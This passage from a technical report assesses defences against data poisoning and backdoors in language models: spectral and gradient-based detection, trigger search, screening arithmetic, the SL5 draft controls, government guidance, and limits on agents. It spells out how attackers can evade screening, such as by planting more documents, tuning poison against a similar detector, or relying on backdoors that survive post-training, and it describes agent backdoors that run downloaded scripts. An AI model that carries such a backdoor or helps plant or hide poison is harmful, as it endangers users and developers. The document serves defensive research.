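This method needs a trained model and enough poison to influence $v$. If a share $p$ of the items lies a distance $\Delta$ from the others, they add roughly $p\Delta^2$ to the variance in that direction. To match ordinary variation of size $\sigma$, the distance must be about $\sigma/\sqrt{p}$. With 100 poisoned examples in a fine-tuning set of 10,000, the required distance is $10\sigma$, which is possible if the backdoor is distinctive. With 250 documents in a billion, it is $2{,}000\sigma$, so the poison would almost certainly not affect $v$. Developers could group documents by source or subject and search each group, which would raise $p$ in the group that contains the attack.

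Clean data also contains clusters. *TraceGuard* (2026) combines six features to find poisoned pairs of images and captions. The paper also tests this method on public image collections with no added poison, so every removal was a false alarm. Some clean pairs ranked as suspicious on several features at once, so requiring the features to agree doesn't eliminate false alarms.

Tracing starts with a model that has already done something strange. The investigator calculates the gradient of that behaviour, $g(q)$, and looks for training items $z$ whose gradients, $g(z)$, point the same way, for example by ranking the items on $g(q)\cdot g(z)$. Brazilek and colleagues used this kind of comparison on 72 Wikipedia passages. For a full pretraining corpus, calculating one gradient per document takes about as much computation as training the model again, so an investigator would first narrow the search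 by date, subject or source. Tracing could find the gradient-matched poison of Bouaziz and colleagues, but only if the investigator already knew their secret prompt and response.

A developer can also search a finished model for triggers. The search looks for a string $t$ that makes a suspected payload $b$ as probable as possible across many ordinary prompts:

$$\max_{t}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta(b\mid x_i,t).$$

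To search for a trigger, the developer has to guess the payload, or at least its type, such as running a downloaded script. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $3\times10^{23}$ strings of five tokens, so the developer has to use gradients to guide the search instead of trying every string. Finding a trigger doesn't prove that anyone attacked the model, since Khaddaj and colleagues found that a tennis ball acted as a trigger in an ordinary image classifier. The search can still be useful, because a string that makes an agent run unknown code is dangerous whether or not anyone planted it.

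### 250 poisoned documents in a billion

Suppose a developer screens a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, with a detector that catches 90 per cent of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the clean ones. The first rate is close to that in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* and the second to that in *PhantomLint*. These assumptions are generous, because the rates come from different detectors, each of which looks for content that is easier to recognise than fluent poison.

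The detector flags 225 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones, so only one flagged document in 4,400 is poisoned. It misses 25 poisoned documents, which is probably too few for the gibberish backdoor, since the attack of Souly and colleagues failed with 100. The detector would therefore stop an attacker who planted exactly 250 documents and did not expect the screening.

An attacker who expects it can plant more. If the detector catches a share $d$ of the poison, the attacker needs

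$$n=\frac{250}{1-d}$$

documents in the unscreened corpus for 250 to survive.

| Detection rate | Left from 250 documents | Needed for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8% (perplexity filter on MMLU poison) | 243 | 257 |
| 50% | 125 | 500 |
| 90% | 25 | 2,500 |
| 99% | 2 or 3 | 25,000 |

Graf and colleagues' estimates imply that an attacker would have to post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into a corpus. A detector that caught 90 per cent of them would raise this to 63,000, and one that caught 99 per cent would raise it to 630,000. Someone who posts that many comments is more likely to attract attention, so screening also helps moderators and people who check provenance.

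The formula assumes that the detector treats each document independently, which is doubtful when the documents follow the same pattern. An attacker who can test drafts on a similar detector will keep the pattern that passes. The detection rate for that attack could be close to zero, even if the detector scored well in its published test.

Losing a million clean documents matters little unless the losses are concentrated in one language or subject. If half of them were in a language with only a million documents, the developer would lose half its text in that language. Khodayari and colleagues found that many pages containing typical injection phrases were tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so a detector for such phrases could remove much of what a model might learn about the attack. At the 5 per cent false-alarm rate used for the perplexity filter, the developer would lose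 50 million clean documents.

### The SL5 draft's controls

Thiergart and colleagues propose mandatory controls for screening incoming data. Most of these controls add to those in a general NIST catalogue, and the proposal keeps the catalogue's codes.

| Control | What the laboratory must do |
|---|---|
| AC-4, information flow | Hold all external data in a staging area physically separate from internal systems, release only data that passes screening, and quarantine the rest |
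| AC-4(15), detection | Examine text, images, sound, video, code and structured data for poisoning, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples |
| AC-4(9), human review | Have people review quarantined data, including cases where the detector was unsure or failed to run |
| SI-3, malicious code | Update detectors automatically, send alerts and deal with false positives, as for computer viruses |
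| SI-3, analysis of malicious code | Keep samples of detected attacks, study them, share signs of an attack with reviewers and security staff, and record which detector version screened which data |

The draft sets no detection or false-alarm rate. Each laboratory chooses its own thresholds through a risk assessment, with stricter ones for training data and infrastructure code. *About the SL5 Task Force and this standard* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still lists the version as 0.1 after an update on 4 June.

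Staging isolation, or holding incoming data in a separate area until it passes screening, is useful even with a weak detector. It gives a laboratory one place to apply a new test and keeps unscreened pages away from graders, rewriters and research agents. However, a detector that is itself a language model has to read every hostile page. The laboratory would be wise to let it output only a score, so that an injected instruction can corrupt only that score.

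Antivirus practice is a less useful guide to collecting samples. An antivirus company can often recognise a virus from a captured copy, but Poison Fountain writes new text for each request. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 of its responses and found that 98 per cent were unique. Its developer also announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. A list of known bad files would therefore catch almost none of its future output. Captured samples could still help to train a classifier, although it might learn only the patterns of one generator.

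The record of detector versions helps the laboratory plan later scans. If a model has already trained on data that only an older detector had passed, the laboratory can also use the record to at least identify which model to investigate.

### What human reviewers could do

The draft's overview says that data stays in the staging area until it has been through automated detection and human review, which suggests that people look at everything. But the control itself requires human review only of quarantined data, and a laboratory may review either all of that data or a sample large enough to check the detector.

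Reviewing every document by hand is impossible at corpus scale. At a minute each, a billion documents would take almost 17 million hours, or a year's work for more than 8,000 people. The million documents flagged in the example would take about 17,000 hours, or a year's work for eight or nine people. If the false-alarm rate were 5 per cent, reviewing the flagged documents in a year would take more than 400 people. A large laboratory could therefore have people review flagged data, provided that its detector raises few false alarms.

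However, reviewing flagged documents cannot find the 25 poisoned documents that the detector missed. It can only return clean documents to the corpus, and reviewers' mistakes will return some poisoned ones too. A reviewer who judged 480 documents a day would see a poisoned one about every nine working days, and could easily become inattentive in between. For ordinary web text, a laboratory might do better to delete everything flagged and have its reviewers check only scarce data, such as expert answers or software it needs.

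Sampling has a similar problem. A random sample of 300 flagged documents would have only a 6 or 7 per cent chance of containing any of the 225 poisoned ones, so it would be a good way to measure false alarms but a very poor way to measure detection. To measure detection, the laboratory would have to add its own test items to the incoming data and count how many the detector caught. The result would apply only to attacks that resemble the test items.

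### Requiring screening that may not work

Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", citing two surveys from 2018. The tests from 2025 and 2026 support the same view. Thiergart and colleagues list whether robust detection is possible at all as an open question, and require laboratories to invest in research on it.

Requiring screening is reasonable even though it is an imperfect defence, because it catches crude attacks, raises the number of documents an attacker has to plant, and creates records that investigators can use later. But some of the draft's wording overstates what screening can do. One control requires detectors to resist bypass attempts, which no known detector can do against the adversary the draft describes. Another describes the architecture as preventing "unscreened or malicious data" from reaching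 internal systems. The architecture can keep out unscreened data, but it can keep out malicious data only if the detector recognises it. A laboratory could follow every step and still train on poisoned data, so an auditor could confirm that the laboratory had screened its data but not that the data was clean.

### Government guidance, European law and published pipelines

*AI Data Security* (May 2025) relies more on integrity checks. The US National Security Agency issued it with CISA (the US civilian cyber security agency), the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The document recommends keeping a signed, append-only record of every change to a dataset, checking the database's certificate before each training run, and stopping the run if the check fails. Like other integrity checks, these steps protect data only after it has been collected.

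The agencies also recommend anomaly detection and cleaning the data before every round of training. They call filtering web-scale data "a best-effort endeavor" and concede that they cannot prescribe precise methods for it. They advise organisations that cannot check their data properly to avoid web-crawled datasets until there are better ways to establish trust. Hardly any developer of a large language model could follow this advice, because most of the available text comes from the web.

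For developers who do use crawled data, the guidance suggests accepting only what many websites agree on, such as an image and caption that appear together on many of them. This would stop someone who controls a single domain, but not someone who repeated the marrow claim in comments on several hundred sites. It would also remove true information that only one site has published.

The agencies also recommend adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data. This might help against a biased claim or general sabotage, but extra clean data did little to prevent the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later in 2025. The agencies also say that abrupt changes in a model's performance are more likely than gradual ones to indicate an attack, but a dormant backdoor may not change performance at all.

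The guidance from the NSA and its partners says that developers should not store suspicious data, while Thiergart and colleagues, in the SL5 draft, want laboratories to keep samples for study. A laboratory could largely satisfy both by keeping the samples in quarantine, away from any system that trains models.

The Australian Signals Directorate, the parent body of the Australian Cyber Security Centre, warns in *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) that the effectiveness of many new AI security tools is hard to verify. As a partial remedy, the NSA guidance says developers should describe their filtering methods and provide test results. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend government-led exercises in which security companies try to poison frontier models. Such exercises would test a whole pipeline against people who adapt to it, which tests of single detectors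 rarely do.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity, including measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pretrained components and adversarial examples. Like the SL5 draft, it sets no detection rate. The article applies to systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring, so it does not directly govern how developers of general language models screen a crawl.

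Commercial developers publish little about their filters, but several public pipelines show common practice. FineWeb, C4, DCLM and StarCoder2 select documents mainly for their form and quality, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues note that published pipelines leave out perplexity filters. They ran poisoned data from three published attacks through such pipelines, including the preference-data backdoor of Rando and Tramèr. The poisoned examples survived filtering at rates within 6.4 percentage points of those for their clean originals. Developers should not count these pipelines as a security measure, because they were built to improve models.

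### Screening compared with other defences

| Defence | Works best against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Gibberish, hidden text, known attack patterns | Fluent poison and attackers who test against the detector |
| Rewriting | Triggers and exact wording | False or biased claims survive |
| Trusted sources | Anonymous outsiders | Too little text for pretraining; insiders and compromised suppliers |
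| Post-training | Payloads that the developer knows and trains against | Unknown payloads |
| Limits on agents | Payloads that need a forbidden action | Biased answers and subtly faulty code |

Unlike screening, rewriting doesn't require the developer to work out which documents are poisoned. Combining the two can greatly increase the number of documents an attacker needs. If screening removed 90 per cent of gibberish documents and rewriting left 1.2 per cent of the remainder intact, as in Graf and colleagues' test, the attacker would need about 208,000 documents for 250 to survive. The true number could be lower, because the documents that rewriting damages most easily may be the same ones a filter would catch.

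Trusted sources may not supply enough text for pretraining, but a developer could give their text more weight or save it for the last part of training.

Post-training does not reliably remove a backdoor planted earlier. It worked for Souly and colleagues when they trained directly against the payload, but ordinary fine-tuning made Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor more active. Hu and colleagues also note that poison written as ordinary prose contains no chat template for a filter to detect. A developer could therefore have accepted the poisoned data, trained on it and approved the model without noticing the backdoor.

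Limits on what a deployed agent may do could still stop that attack, because they don't depend on recognising the data or the trigger. A system that lets an agent contact only approved addresses, or asks a person before running downloaded code, would block the attacker's script. Banerjee and Aarne call this approach AI control, and describe it as accepting that nobody may ever be certain a model is sound. They consider it as underdeveloped as data auditing. These limits also restrict legitimate work, since setting up a computer often involves downloading and running a script. An agent with a different payload could do harm through permitted actions, such as writing a small flaw into code its user asked for.
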